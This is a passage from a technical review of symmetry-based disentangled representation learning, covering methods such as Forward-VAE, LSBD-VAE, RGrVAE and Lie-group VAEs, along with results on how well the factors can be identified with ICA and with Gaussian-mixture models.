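They tested two methods in a simulated world where a round agent can move left, right, up or down and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. The first method trains a variant of CCI-VAE on images, then trains a separate network to predict how each action changes the code. The code had two coordinates, and the second network correctly predicted how it changes when the agent crosses an edge.

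The second method, Forward-VAE, learns a linear code and the effects of the actions together. The code has four coordinates, and each action has its own 4 × 4 matrix. For left and right, training can adjust only the upper-left 2 × 2 block, while for up and down it can adjust only the lower-right block. All other entries are those of the identity matrix, which leaves a code unchanged. The model minimises

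(reconstruction error) + γ · (KL penalty) + ‖A(a)z − z′‖²,

where z and z′ are the codes before and after the action a, A(a) is the matrix for that action, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

After training on 15,000 transitions, the two blocks of the code represented horizontal and vertical position. The learned matrices were very close to rotations by about 60 degrees, with a mean squared difference of around 0.0001. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found this surprising because the objective does not require rotations. The wrap-round may explain much of this result. Six steps of 60 degrees complete the circle. A real 2 × 2 matrix that first returns every code to its starting point after six steps must be a rotation by 60 degrees, up to a change of coordinates.

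The model separated the two axes because its designers had fixed the block structure of the matrices. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues let training adjust every entry, a record of the actions was still enough for the model to learn an equivariant code in which the actions had linear effects, but the code mixed horizontal and vertical position.

Ordinary VAEs do not seem to learn linear factorised codes by themselves. A CCI-VAE with four coordinates used only two. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (2020) compares Forward-VAE with other VAEs by finding, for each model's code, the matrices that best predict the effect of an action. The results suggest that the other models do not effectively learn a linear factorised code.

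Small errors in the matrices accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead. A rotation matrix has determinant 1, so it preserves areas. If a learned matrix had determinant 0.99, applying it a hundred times would give an overall determinant of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and the code would shrink towards 0. In the experiment, the determinant collapsed to 0 after many steps.

### The inverse-model test

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then tested whether these codes make a later task easier. The task was to learn an inverse model, which works out which action the agent took from the codes before and after it. They trained random forests on four kinds of code and varied the number of transitions and the maximum depth of the trees:

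| Code | Coordinates | When it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-VAE (linear, factorised) | 4 | Many transitions, shallow trees |
| CCI-VAE variant (factorised, not linear) | 2 | Few transitions, deep trees |
| CCI-VAE | 4 | – |
| Ordinary autoencoder (not factorised) | 2 | – |

The smaller data set had 1,000 transitions and the larger one 10,000. With enough data and deep enough trees, all four codes reached almost 100% accuracy. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the advantage of the factorised codes not very substantial and the results preliminary. The comparison also favours Forward-VAE, because only its encoder was trained using recorded actions, and the task was to predict those actions. Its advantage with shallow trees may come from this extra information as well as from the linear form of the code.

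### Walls, food and hidden objects

Many ordinary changes are not symmetries. An agent that eats an item cannot bring it back, so eating has no inverse and cannot belong to a group. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues add that placing an object in their world breaks the group structure where the agent is close to the object, but not elsewhere.

Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, work out exactly when the definition can describe everything an agent does. Every action must be possible in every state and have an inverse that works in every state, which is a stronger requirement than the agent having some way back from each state.

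Their simplest example is a wrapped grid of two columns and two rows. The agent's moves amount to four distinct transformations: staying put, changing column, changing row, and changing both. Suppose there is a wall on one side of a cell, and a blocked move leaves the agent where it is. If the agent is beside the wall and tries to go right, it stays in its cell. If it goes right from the neighbouring cell, it wraps round into that same cell. No single action can undo "right", because it would have to send the agent from that cell to two different cells. The agent can still always return to where it was. The wall raises the number of distinct transformations from 4 to 26, and they no longer form a group.

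The result also depends on how one treats impossible actions. If the agent can't select a blocked move, the same wall gives 59 transformations instead of 26. In a small ring-shaped world with one item to eat, the number is 64 if trying to eat when the item isn't there counts as doing nothing, and 20 if the agent can eat only when the item is there. Dean and colleagues extend both equivariance and the split into parts to such worlds, using structures that do not require inverses. They offer this as a mathematical foundation, not a learning method.

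Hidden objects cause a different problem. If a box hides a ball, two states with the ball in different places give the same image and therefore the same code. Moving the box away then gives two different images, so the result can't be predicted from the code alone. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could resolve this by looking from another angle. Their definition also excludes some intuitive separations, such as splitting the rotations of a solid object into rotations about three axes, because the order of those rotations matters.

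### Symmetric images

In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) argue that splitting the code fails even for simple reversible transformations. They prove that no continuous encoder can split the code for a finite group acting on the space of all possible images. Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, so small changes in the image cannot cause abrupt changes in the code.

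Rotating an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees gives the same image. If one corner has a tiny mark, the rotated image is slightly different, so the encoder should record a rotation of 120 degrees. As the mark shrinks, the two images become indistinguishable, but their orientation codes must stay 120 degrees apart, so the encoder has to be discontinuous at the unmarked triangle. A blank image is a simpler case, since no shift or rotation changes it.

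The ball on the grid does not have this problem because every shift changes its image. Besides the three conditions of the 2018 definition, the proof also assumes that the orientation part of the code contains only orientation. Without this assumption, an encoder could place a blank image at the centre of the circle, where rotation has no effect, and use a second circle that turns three times as fast for shapes like the triangle. But the distance from the centre would then depend on the shape, so the orientation part would contain information about shape.

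Bouchacourt and colleagues also found problems in practice when they trained an autoencoder on pairs of images with a known rotation between them. A fixed matrix rotated the first two coordinates of the code by the corresponding angle and left the others unchanged, and the decoder had to produce the rotated image. This worked for some handwritten digits but failed for others. On a collection of 2,000 simple shapes in all orientations, the model often replaced the shape with a different, more typical one. They acknowledge that a larger model with more training might do better, though it could not be perfect by their definition.

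Their alternative gives each kind of transformation its own operator rather than its own part of the code. The operator may change every coordinate, and the encoder only has to be equivariant. This allows transformations whose order matters, and they show that a linear encoder is enough for shifts and for rotations in fixed steps. However, a person can no longer read an object's position or orientation from particular coordinates, which was a main reason for wanting a factorised code.

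### Symmetry as a general principle

*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022), a later review, argues that symmetries should guide the search for good representations in both machines and brains. A system that only names objects can discard their position and lighting, but if its future tasks are unknown, any information it discards might be needed later. The review therefore favours equivariant codes, which keep this information and arrange it by transformation.

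They draw on physics, machine learning and neuroscience. In physics, Noether's theorem links conservation laws to continuous symmetries. Momentum, for example, is conserved because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. They expect codes that reflect symmetries to be useful because intelligence evolved in a physical world and the tasks people care about involve physical objects. This is an argument by analogy. Even if the laws are the same everywhere, it doesn't follow that a code for a room should have a separate part for each object's position, and many everyday tasks involve irreversible changes such as cutting or eating.

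The evidence from machine learning is stronger, but it mostly concerns symmetries that designers already knew. Convolutional networks, which process every region of an image in the same way, are equivariant to shifts, so they learn from fewer examples. The review reports that building a symmetry into a network usually works better than having the network learn it from altered copies of the data. Neither finding shows that a representation should split into separate parts.

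The review describes an experiment that compared single neurons in the face-processing areas of monkeys with the coordinates of a factorised model. Individual neurons closely matched individual coordinates, and the activity of twelve neurons was enough to produce recognisable pictures of new faces. This supports the idea that some neurons each track a single attribute, but the experiment did not test whether their responses change according to the rules of a symmetry group.

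Higgins, Racanière and Rezende concede that most unsupervised methods are not designed directly to learn a symmetry-based code. These methods often lose the cyclic structure, as CCI-VAE did on the grid, and they perform poorly on larger problems.

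## How are symmetries learned from data, and how much must be known beforehand?

Forward-VAE needed a record of every action, and its designers fixed in advance which coordinates each action could change. Other methods start with less: labels for only some of the transformations, actions whose effects are unknown, pairs of images with no record of the action, or still images alone. These methods must replace the missing information with assumptions, which become less able to single out the right factors as more information is missing.

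### A known group and some labelled transformations

In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) asked how many transformations need labels when the designer already knows the symmetry group, its decomposition and its matrices. Suppose a white square moves on a canvas whose opposite edges are joined. The designer specifies a code made of two circles, one for each direction of movement, and specifies that shifting the square by a quarter of the canvas rotates the matching circle by a quarter turn. The encoder still has to learn where on the circles each image belongs.

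To train and judge such an encoder, they needed a measure of how far it is from equivariance. Take a set of images produced from one starting image by known transformations. Encode each image, then undo its transformation in the code. If the encoder is equivariant, all the results land on the same point. The score is their average squared distance from their mean:

D = (1/N) Σ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹ h(xₙ) − M‖²,

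where h(xₙ) is the code of the nth image, ρ(gₙ) is the matrix of the transformation that produced it, and M is the mean of the undone codes. A perfect code scores 0. For example, take pictures of an aeroplane at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and suppose that the encoder places them on the circle at 0, 90, 180 and 180 degrees. Undoing the rotations gives three points at (1, 0) and one at (0, −1). Their mean is (0.75, −0.25), and the score is 0.375.

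For a code from another method, the matrices are unknown, so the program searches for them. For each component group, it isolates the variation that group causes and keeps the two directions in which the code varies most. It then tries rotations at different whole-number speeds and keeps the speed with the best score. Because the search may miss a better set of matrices, the result is an upper bound on the true score.

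The method that Tonnaer and colleagues built on this score is LSBD-VAE, where LSBD stands for linear symmetry-based disentanglement. Its training alternates between two kinds of step:

1. With unlabelled images, train a VAE whose codes must lie on the circles.
2. With a labelled pair, encode both images and undo the known transformation in the second code. Average the two results and move the average back onto the circles. Add the mean squared distance from this average to the loss, multiplied by a weight (100 in the main tests). The decoder then rebuilds both images from the average, with the transformation applied again for the second image, so it has to follow the group too.

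They tested the method on three sets of 4,096 images. Each set combines 64 values of one cyclic factor with 64 of another: the two positions of a square, the angle and hue of an arrow, and the viewing angle and colour of a 3D aeroplane. The mean scores over ten runs (lower is better) were:

| Method | Square | Arrow | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six ordinary VAE methods | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
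| LSBD-VAE, no labelled pairs | 0.75 | 1.63 | 1.17 |
| 256 labelled pairs | 0.10 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| 512 labelled pairs | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 768 labelled pairs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Every image in one labelled pair | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The circles alone help little, since without labels the method does about as badly as ordinary VAEs. The square needed 512 labelled pairs, which involve a quarter of its images, and the arrow needed 768. For the aeroplane, 256 pairs brought nearly all the improvement, but the code never became exact. Each label also gives more information than a share-pair or change-pair label, because it specifies the exact transformation in both factors.

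An agent that records its own movements can collect such labels easily. Tonnaer and colleagues imitated this with 50 random walks of 100 steps each, which gave about 5,000 labelled steps, more than the number of images. They got scores of 0.005, 0.016 and 0.185 on the three sets.

Real objects also differ in ways that no symmetry describes. To allow for this, Tonnaer and colleagues gave the code one circle for the viewing angle and five ordinary coordinates for the object's identity. On COIL-100, which shows 100 objects on a turntable, this code scored 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the best ordinary VAE. On renderings of 626 aeroplane models, it scored 0.04, compared with 0.28. In both tests the method had the relative angles of all the images of each object, so the results don't show how few labels would be enough.

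The comparison also included Ada-GVAE, which did poorly on the first three datasets. But those datasets have only two factors, and both changed within the training pairs. The members of each pair therefore shared no factor values, so the result is not evidence against learning from pairs.

### Known actions, unknown group

An agent usually knows which action it took but not how that action changes its code. In *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020) keep the record of actions but drop the fixed blocks of Forward-VAE. They assume only that every action rotates the code.

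Any rotation in n dimensions is a product of rotations that each turn one pair of coordinates, and there are n(n − 1)/2 such pairs. With four coordinates, each action therefore has six angles, and a world with four moves has 24 angles to learn. The encoder scales every code to length 1, because rotations preserve length. Training repeats these steps:

1. Encode one observation from a recorded sequence.
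2. Multiply the code by the matrix for the next recorded action, decode the result, and compare it with the real next observation.
3. Continue from the multiplied code, without encoding again, usually for five actions in all.
4. Adjust the encoder, the decoder and the angles to reduce the total error plus a multiple of a penalty on entanglement.

For each action, the penalty adds up the squares of all its angles except the largest:

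L = Σₐ Σ (θᵃᵢⱼ)², leaving out the largest angle of each action a.

An action that rotates only one plane incurs no penalty, whatever the angle. If it rotates one plane by 0.6 radians and another by 0.2, the penalty is 0.04.

They tried this on a ball that moves on a wrapped grid of 10 columns and 10 rows. Training ended at an entanglement of 0.00012 with the penalty in the loss and 0.32 without it. Both codes captured the wrapped grid, but only the one trained with the penalty was easy to read. In that code, moving up or down rotated coordinates 1 and 4 by 36 degrees, and moving left or right rotated coordinates 2 and 3 by the same amount. When the code had more than four coordinates, the model did not use the extra ones.

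The penalty encourages each action to stay in one plane, but it does not require different actions to use different planes. In this world, the planes for up and right cannot overlap because of how the moves combine. Going up and then right leads to the same place as going right and then up, but the order would matter if the two planes shared just one coordinate. If both moves used the same plane, each would have to rotate it by a multiple of 36 degrees, because ten steps return the ball to its starting position. The moves could then reach only 10 points on the circle, too few to represent all 100 positions.

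The commands have to change one factor at a time, although the designer does not have to know the group. If the commands were diagonal and vertical steps, the penalty would favour the code (x, y − x) over separate horizontal and vertical positions.

Learning symmetries from actions does not require similar-looking images. In one test, Quessard and colleagues replaced the picture of the ball with a list of zeros with a single 1 in the entry for the ball's cell, which made any two positions equally different. Two VAE methods found no structure in these lists, while the method trained on actions still recovered the wrapped grid.

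A harder test used pictures of a 3D teapot. Six actions rotated the scene by 72 degrees in either direction about one of three axes, and two moved the background forwards or backwards through a cycle of five colours. From a single sequence of 1,000 random actions, the model learned a code with five coordinates. The scene rotations changed coordinates 2, 3 and 4, and the colour actions rotated coordinates 1 and 5. The data did not mark the six scene rotations as belonging together, and under the 2018 definition they cannot be split further. However, the rotation angles sometimes collapsed early in training, and Quessard and colleagues prevented this by raising the penalty sharply halfway through.

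The method also handles continuous actions. For a ball on the surface of a sphere, a small network mapped the axis and angle of each rotation to the angles of its matrix. After training, a rotation about any one of the three axes rotated the code in only one plane.

The result was less clean on pictures of cars and simple 3D scenes, each with two factors that had five values. Five steps complete a cycle, so each step should turn the code by 72 degrees, but for three of the four factors it turned by only 36. The decoder still draws the right images, but after five steps the image is back to the original while its code has turned only halfway round. The matrices therefore lead to a different code from the one the encoder assigns to that image, so the code is not equivariant, although Quessard and colleagues consider it a perfect representation of the cycle. The loss does not penalise this mismatch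 because it compares decoded images, whereas Forward-VAE compares codes.

Keeping each action in one plane also improved predictions. On a 5×5 grid, Quessard and colleagues compared their method with a network that decodes and re-encodes the scene at every step. The network's errors grew quickly over long sequences. Rotation matrices accumulated errors more slowly, and those trained with the penalty did best, probably because a rotation in one plane more easily preserves the cycle and the independence of the two directions.

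### How well do these results replicate?

Tonnaer and colleagues reran both earlier methods. Forward-VAE averaged 0.012 over ten runs on the simulated world from its own paper, so it learns a nearly exact code there. The team could not get reasonable results from it on their own data sets.

The method of Quessard and colleagues worked on some datasets but not others. It scored 0.13 on the renderings of many aeroplane models, 0.40 on COIL-100 and 0.56 on the single aeroplane. On the arrow, it scored 1.18, because it learned the arrow's angle but not its colour. On the square, it scored 1.69, worse than most ordinary VAEs. The result on the square is surprising, since a square on a wrapped canvas is almost the same problem as a ball on a wrapped grid. One possible reason is that the square has 64 positions along each axis instead of 10, so a single step changes the picture much less, but Tonnaer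 and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Quessard and colleagues warn that training can get stuck, and recommend a high learning rate and many updates.

Size is another obstacle, because the number of angles per action grows with the square of the number of coordinates, from 6 for four coordinates to 4,950 for a hundred. Quessard and colleagues expect this growth to become a serious bottleneck when there are many factors.

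### Pairs without action labels

A video of someone else's robot shows what changed but not which command caused it. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, by Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, describes a method that guesses the command. RGrVAE (short for Reinforced GroupVAE, but unrelated to the GroupVAE for grouped observations) has a fixed set of matrices with learnable entries, and trains on pairs of images taken before and after one action:

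1. Encode both images, which gives the codes z and z′.
2. Feed both images to a small network that assigns a probability to each matrix, and draw one matrix at random from these probabilities.
3. Multiply z by the chosen matrix to get a prediction ẑ.
4. Compute the reward ‖z − z′‖² − ‖ẑ − z′‖², which is positive if the matrix brought the code closer to its target.
5. Make the chosen matrix more probable for such pairs if the reward was positive, and less probable if it was negative. Train the other parts to reduce the VAE loss plus a multiple of ‖ẑ − z′‖².

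Step 5 uses a technique from reinforcement learning because the random draw prevents the usual training of a network through its output. Suppose the ball has moved one column to the right on the ten-column grid, and the matrices already have the correct angles. The squared distance between the two codes is 2 − 2 cos 36° = 0.38. Choosing the matrix for "right" removes this distance, so the reward is 0.38. The matrix for "up" leaves the horizontal error and adds a vertical one of the same size, so the reward is −0.38. The matrix for "left" leaves the prediction 72 degrees from its target, so the reward is 0.38 − 1.38 = −1.

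Painter and colleagues judged the codes with an independence score. The score is roughly 1 minus the largest overlap between the directions in which actions from different component groups move the code, so a code in which the groups change separate coordinates scores 1. In the simulated world of Forward-VAE, RGrVAE scored 0.96, Forward-VAE scored 0.99 with full action labels, and six ordinary VAE methods scored between 0.54 and 0.89.

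RGrVAE also worked under several complications. When given more matrices than there were actions, it used between four and six to represent the four actions. Adding photographs behind the moving agent lowered the independence score only to 0.91, although training took about five times as long. When the two images were several actions apart, the method inferred one action at a time, and its estimates of the rotation angles got gradually worse. Painter and colleagues expect the method to suit video if only a few actions happen at once over short periods.

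Even without labels, the method relied on other information. In the simulated world, each matrix could rotate only one of two preselected pairs of coordinates, so the designers had again supplied the blocks. Each pair of images also normally differed by one action on one factor. This is close to the information in Ada-GVAE's unannotated pairs, but the matrices add a rule for what each transformation does.

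On dSprites, RGrVAE had to learn four symmetries at once: horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation. Treating scale as a symmetry required wrapping it, so that enlarging the largest shape gives the smallest one. RGrVAE's independence score was 0.985, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary VAE. The rotation angles were off by about 0.2 radians, or 12 degrees, on average. For the rotation of the shapes, the model learned a cycle of four steps instead of the true ten.

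Painter and colleagues attribute this problem to the shapes themselves, and no labels would remove it. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after half a turn, so some different orientations produce identical images. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny based their objection to split codes on such cases. LSBD-VAE avoids them by assuming that exactly one transformation leads from any image of an object to any other. A plain vase on a turntable would violate this assumption because it looks the same from every angle.

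### Still images and continuous transformations

Methods that learn from still images have no examples of transformations. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Commutative Lie Group VAE for Disentanglement Learning*, therefore represent each image by the transformation that would turn a single imagined standard image into it. The image's code is the matrix of that transformation.

A Lie group is a group whose transformations vary continuously, such as the rotations by any angle. One can build its matrices from a few basic ones with the matrix exponential,

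exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix A describes a very small transformation, and exp(tA) is the result of continuing it for an amount t. For example, if A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), then exp(tA) is the rotation by t radians. The model of Zhu and colleagues learns one basic matrix for each factor and represents an image as

g(t) = exp(t₁A₁ + t₂A₂ + … + t_mA_m).

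The amounts t₁, …, t_m are the coordinates that a person would read. Training runs as follows:

1. An image encoder turns the image into a matrix of 10 rows and 10 columns.
2. A second encoder turns this matrix into the amounts t, with noise and a KL penalty as in any VAE.
3. The exponential turns the amounts back into a matrix, and a decoder turns this matrix into an image.
4. The loss compares the two images and also the two matrices. In a fifth of cases, the decoder receives the first matrix directly, which pushes the two to carry the same information.

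One of two further penalties replaces the missing labels. The weaker one encourages the basic matrices to commute, AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ. If they do, the exponential of the sum equals the product of the separate exponentials in any order, so each amount controls its own transformation. The stronger one encourages AᵢAⱼ = 0 whenever i and j differ. If this holds, all the mixed terms drop out of the series, and each factor adds a separate contribution to the matrix.

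On dSprites, the average scores rose with every addition:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| With two matching matrices in the middle | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| With the exponential as well | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| With the weaker penalty as well | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| With the stronger penalty instead | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The last two rows use the strengths that gave the best MIG, and finding those strengths requires the true factors. On another score, which has published results for rival methods, the best model reached 86.1 on dSprites and 93.2 on Shapes3D, compared with 82.2 and 91 for the best rivals. But the Shapes3D result varied by about 4 points between runs.

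The code that rotates size and colour by 45 degrees helps explain why the stronger penalty does better. It replaces the basic matrices A₁ and A₂ with (A₁ + A₂)/√2 and (A₂ − A₁)/√2. If the original matrices commute, so do the new ones, and the weaker penalty does not distinguish the two codes. If the original matrices have product 0, the product of the new ones is (A₂² − A₁²)/2. This is not 0 if, for example, A₁ and A₂ are rotations in separate planes, so the stronger penalty penalises the new matrices.

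Even the stronger penalty does not identify the factors, because it applies to the matrices and not to the images. The model could have two basic matrices with product 0 whose amounts represent the rotated mixtures of size and colour, and the decoder, an ordinary neural network, could undo the mixing. A DCI score of 0.23 suggests that much mixing remains in practice. Zhu and colleagues also note that the model cannot represent a solid object's rotations about three axes with a separate coordinate for each axis, because the basic transformations have to commute.

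### Still images and assumed cycles

Tao, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Building a Group-based Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement Framework*, assume instead that every factor is a cycle with the same number of steps n, usually 10. They add this assumption to existing VAE methods. To change an image by one step of factor i, the model encodes it, adds 1 to coordinate i, replaces each coordinate z by sin(2πz/n) and cos(2πz/n), and decodes the result. The sine and cosine ensure that n steps lead back to the start.

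Two additional losses ask these changes to behave like a direct product of cycles. If φᵢ is the change by one step of factor i and o is an image, the losses are sums of terms of the form

‖φᵢ(φⱼ(o)) − φⱼ(φᵢ(o))‖  and  ‖φᵢ(φᵢⁿ⁻¹(o)) − o‖.

The first requires that two changes give the same result in either order, and the second requires that n steps restore the original image. Training through n rounds of encoding and decoding would be difficult, so the model takes the first n − 1 steps at once by adding n − 1 to the coordinate.

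Tao and colleagues trained 1,800 models, half of them with the new losses, on five data sets. They averaged the results over several settings and ten random seeds per setting. DCI disentanglement changed as follows on three of the sets:

| Method | dSprites | Cars3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 → 0.46 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| AnnealVAE | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
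| FactorVAE | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.21 → 0.25 | 0.47 → 0.49 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.26 | 0.66 → 0.72 |

The losses help every method, β-VAE the most. The gains are small for FactorVAE and for β-TCVAE on dSprites, which both already penalise dependence between coordinates. Scores also usually vary less between runs, which matters because these methods' results depend heavily on the random seed.

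The assumption about cycles is false for most factors in these data sets. For example, the size of a shape does not return to its starting value after ten enlargements. The false assumption seems to do little harm, but the loss based on it contributes less than the loss on order. In a separate test with AnnealVAE on dSprites, adding both losses raised the score from 0.27 to 0.38. Adding only the loss on order raised it to 0.34, and adding only the loss on cycles raised it to 0.28. Changing n from 10 to 15 made no difference.

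It is not obvious why the losses help, because both can be 0 even for a code that mixes size with colour. If the encoder recovers exactly the code from which the decoder generated an image, adding 1 to coordinate i and then to coordinate j gives the same code as the reverse order, whatever the coordinates mean, and n steps return to the starting code by construction. The losses can therefore only penalise a model whose encoder and decoder fail to invert each other on altered codes. Tao and colleagues similarly describe the effect as a consistency check that keeps the space of codes from collapsing or bending.

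Tao and colleagues' theory has the same gap. They prove that three conditions together give a factorised code. The model's design and the two losses address the first two. The third is that the learned changes match real transformations of the world. For this they could derive only a necessary condition, which is that the coordinates must be independent when the factors are. The rotated code for size and colour also meets that condition. They state that their method does not solve identifiability.

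## Can assumptions about the data generator replace supervision?

Penalties on the code alone cannot identify the factors, because a decoder that can compute any function can undo whatever mixing the code contains. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways around this problem, which are to restrict the decoder or to assume more about how the factors are distributed. Some versions of both need no labels, pairs or recorded conditions.

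This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which places no limits on the generator. The theorem's proof mixes the factors and relies on the decoder to unmix them, so it fails if the model is not allowed to use such a decoder. For uniform size and colour, for example, the theorem's construction rotates the pair by 45 degrees on the normal scale. Two shapes with colour 0.50 and sizes 0.990 and 0.999 then get the codes (0.950, 0.050) and (0.986, 0.014). They are 0.009 apart in the true factors but 0.050 apart in the new code. Near the middle of the range, the construction hardly changes distances. So if equal steps in the true factors change the image by equal amounts, equal steps in the new code do not, and a model whose decoder must preserve distances cannot use that code.

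The images alone don't show which factors are the true ones. That information comes from the assumption about the generator instead of from labels, so the assumption has to be true.

### Decoders that preserve distances

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* applies this idea simply, by training an ordinary autoencoder and then running linear ICA on its codes. If the true generator and the learned decoder both preserve distances, and the model reconstructs every image perfectly, then the map from the true factors through the image to the learned code also preserves distances. The code is therefore a rotated copy of the factors, possibly reflected or shifted. If the factors are also independent and not normally distributed, ICA can undo the rotation, leaving only their order and signs undetermined.

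No real generator preserves distances exactly, so the theorems allow local distances to stretch or shrink by a factor of up to 1 + L. One theorem shows that the codes from two perfectly trained runs agree up to a rotation, with an error of at most √(2L + L²) times constants that do not depend on the model. It assumes almost nothing about the data and also applies to the inner layers of classifiers and language models. But the bound grows quickly when L is small, reaching 0.14 times the constants at a distortion of 1% and 0.46 times at 10%. Recovering the true factors also requires perfect reconstruction and the assumptions about the generator.

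Whether a generator preserves distances depends on the factors. If a white square 10 pixels wide moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels change, wherever the square is. If the square is 20 pixels wide, 40 pixels change. The assumption therefore fits well when only position varies, but when size varies too, the fit worsens as the range of sizes grows. According to the paper, the assumption is difficult to test directly, so the experiments test its consequences.

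Some of these experiments compare the codes of two separately trained models. Without ICA, the codes can be matched by reordering their coordinates. The best possible rotation matches them more closely, but finding it requires both codes for the same inputs. ICA, which works on each code separately, closed 25% of the gap between these two matches for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 40% for an image classifier. It closed nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. These figures measure agreement between runs and don't show that either code matches the true factors.

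Tests on images with known factors address that question. The table gives the modularity scores from these tests, which are high if each coordinate encodes only one factor. Falcor3D consists of rendered images of a living room, and Isaac3D of a kitchen.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Best of three specialised methods | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
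| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

ICA improves the plain autoencoder a lot on three data sets but hardly at all on MPI3D, the only one made of real photographs. A factor may still be spread over several coordinates. The recipe averages 0.40 on a score for this, compared with 0.59 for β-TCVAE, one of the specialised methods.

The paper calls these results state of the art, but its comparison omits latent quantisation. Hsu and colleagues proposed that method in the same 2023 paper that supplied the specialised methods' scores. The experiment also used the true factors to choose among trained models, so although training needed no labels, the scores show what the recipe can achieve when labels are available for selection.

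The last test used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to tell whether the cells had undergone a given genetic change, using images from laboratory plates it had not seen. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. For the gene MTOR, the original codes scored 0.663. Whitening, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, raised this to 0.690, and ICA raised it to 0.705. A random rotation after whitening scored 0.679, so the choice of axes mattered. ICA scored highest for all six genes, although its advantage over whitening alone was between 0.004 and 0.025. The new axes are useful for this task, but the true factors of these images are unknown, so the test cannot show whether each axis represents a single biological or technical factor.

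### Mixtures with unrecorded components

ICA cannot help if the factors are normal, because a standard normal distribution looks the same after any rotation. A mixture of normal distributions need not have this problem. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) assumes that the code comes from a Gaussian mixture, in which the model picks one of several normal distributions, called components, at random and draws the code from it. The components correspond to the factories that make shapes with different variances, except that nobody records which factory made which shape.

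Wu also assumes a piecewise-affine decoder. Such a decoder divides the space of codes into regions and has one rule for each, which multiplies the code by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0, have this form. The main theorem has three conditions:

- **No symmetry in the mixture.** The only affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift) that leaves the mixture unchanged is the identity, which moves nothing.
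- **A boundary for every rule.** For each rule of the decoder, there is a boundary in the space of observations where it is the only rule that starts to contribute, or the only one that stops.
- **No coincidences.** No two combinations of a component and a rule produce the same normal distribution. The learned model must meet this condition too.

A symmetric mixture shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a single factor follows an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), which is unchanged if every value switches sign. One decoder outputs the factor as it is. Another does the same except that it switches the sign of values between −1 and 1. Both decoders are one-to-one and produce exactly the same distribution of observations, but no affine map of the code turns one into the other. (The second decoder also violates the condition against coincidences.)

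### A mixture without symmetries

Adding a second component to a standard normal distribution in the plane can remove all its symmetries. One example is an equal mixture of N((0, 0), I) and N((3, 1), diag(1, 4)), where the first coordinate is size and the second is colour.

A mixture of two distinct normal distributions can be split into normal components in only one way. An affine map x → Ax + b that leaves the mixture unchanged must therefore either map each component to itself or swap the two.

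Suppose first that it keeps both:

1. The first component's mean stays at (0, 0), so b = 0.
2. Its covariance matrix stays equal to I, so AAᵀ = I. This makes A a rotation or a reflection.
3. The second covariance matrix also stays the same, so A diag(1, 4) Aᵀ = diag(1, 4). A rotation or reflection can do this only if it maps each axis onto itself, which leaves four matrices, diag(±1, ±1).
4. The second mean stays at (3, 1). Changing either sign would move it, so A = I.

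If the second mean were (3, 0), reversing the sign of colour would still be possible.

A swap would have to satisfy

A I Aᵀ = diag(1, 4)  and  A diag(1, 4) Aᵀ = I.

If we take determinants, the first equation gives (det A)² = 4 and the second gives 4(det A)² = 1, or (det A)² = 1/4, so no A satisfies both. An affine map multiplies all areas by the same factor, so it cannot enlarge one component while shrinking the other, which leaves the identity as the only symmetry.

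### From an affine map to single coordinates

The proof compares two models that produce the same observations. In any region of the observation space where the same rules contribute, the density is a sum of normal densities, one for each pair of a component and a contributing rule. Distinct normal densities are linearly independent, so both models contain the same ones with the same weights. At a boundary where one rule appears alone, a full set of components appears with it. Matching this set across the models gives an affine map from one code to the other. Every rule gives the same map, because two different maps would differ by a symmetry of the mixture, and the mixture has no symmetries.

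Wu concludes that a perfect fit recovers the mixture and the decoder up to a single affine map of the code. If the decoder is also one-to-one, a perfect fit recovers the code of each observation up to the same map. Earlier work by Kivva and colleagues on the same kind of model recovered the decoder only if it was continuous and one-to-one.

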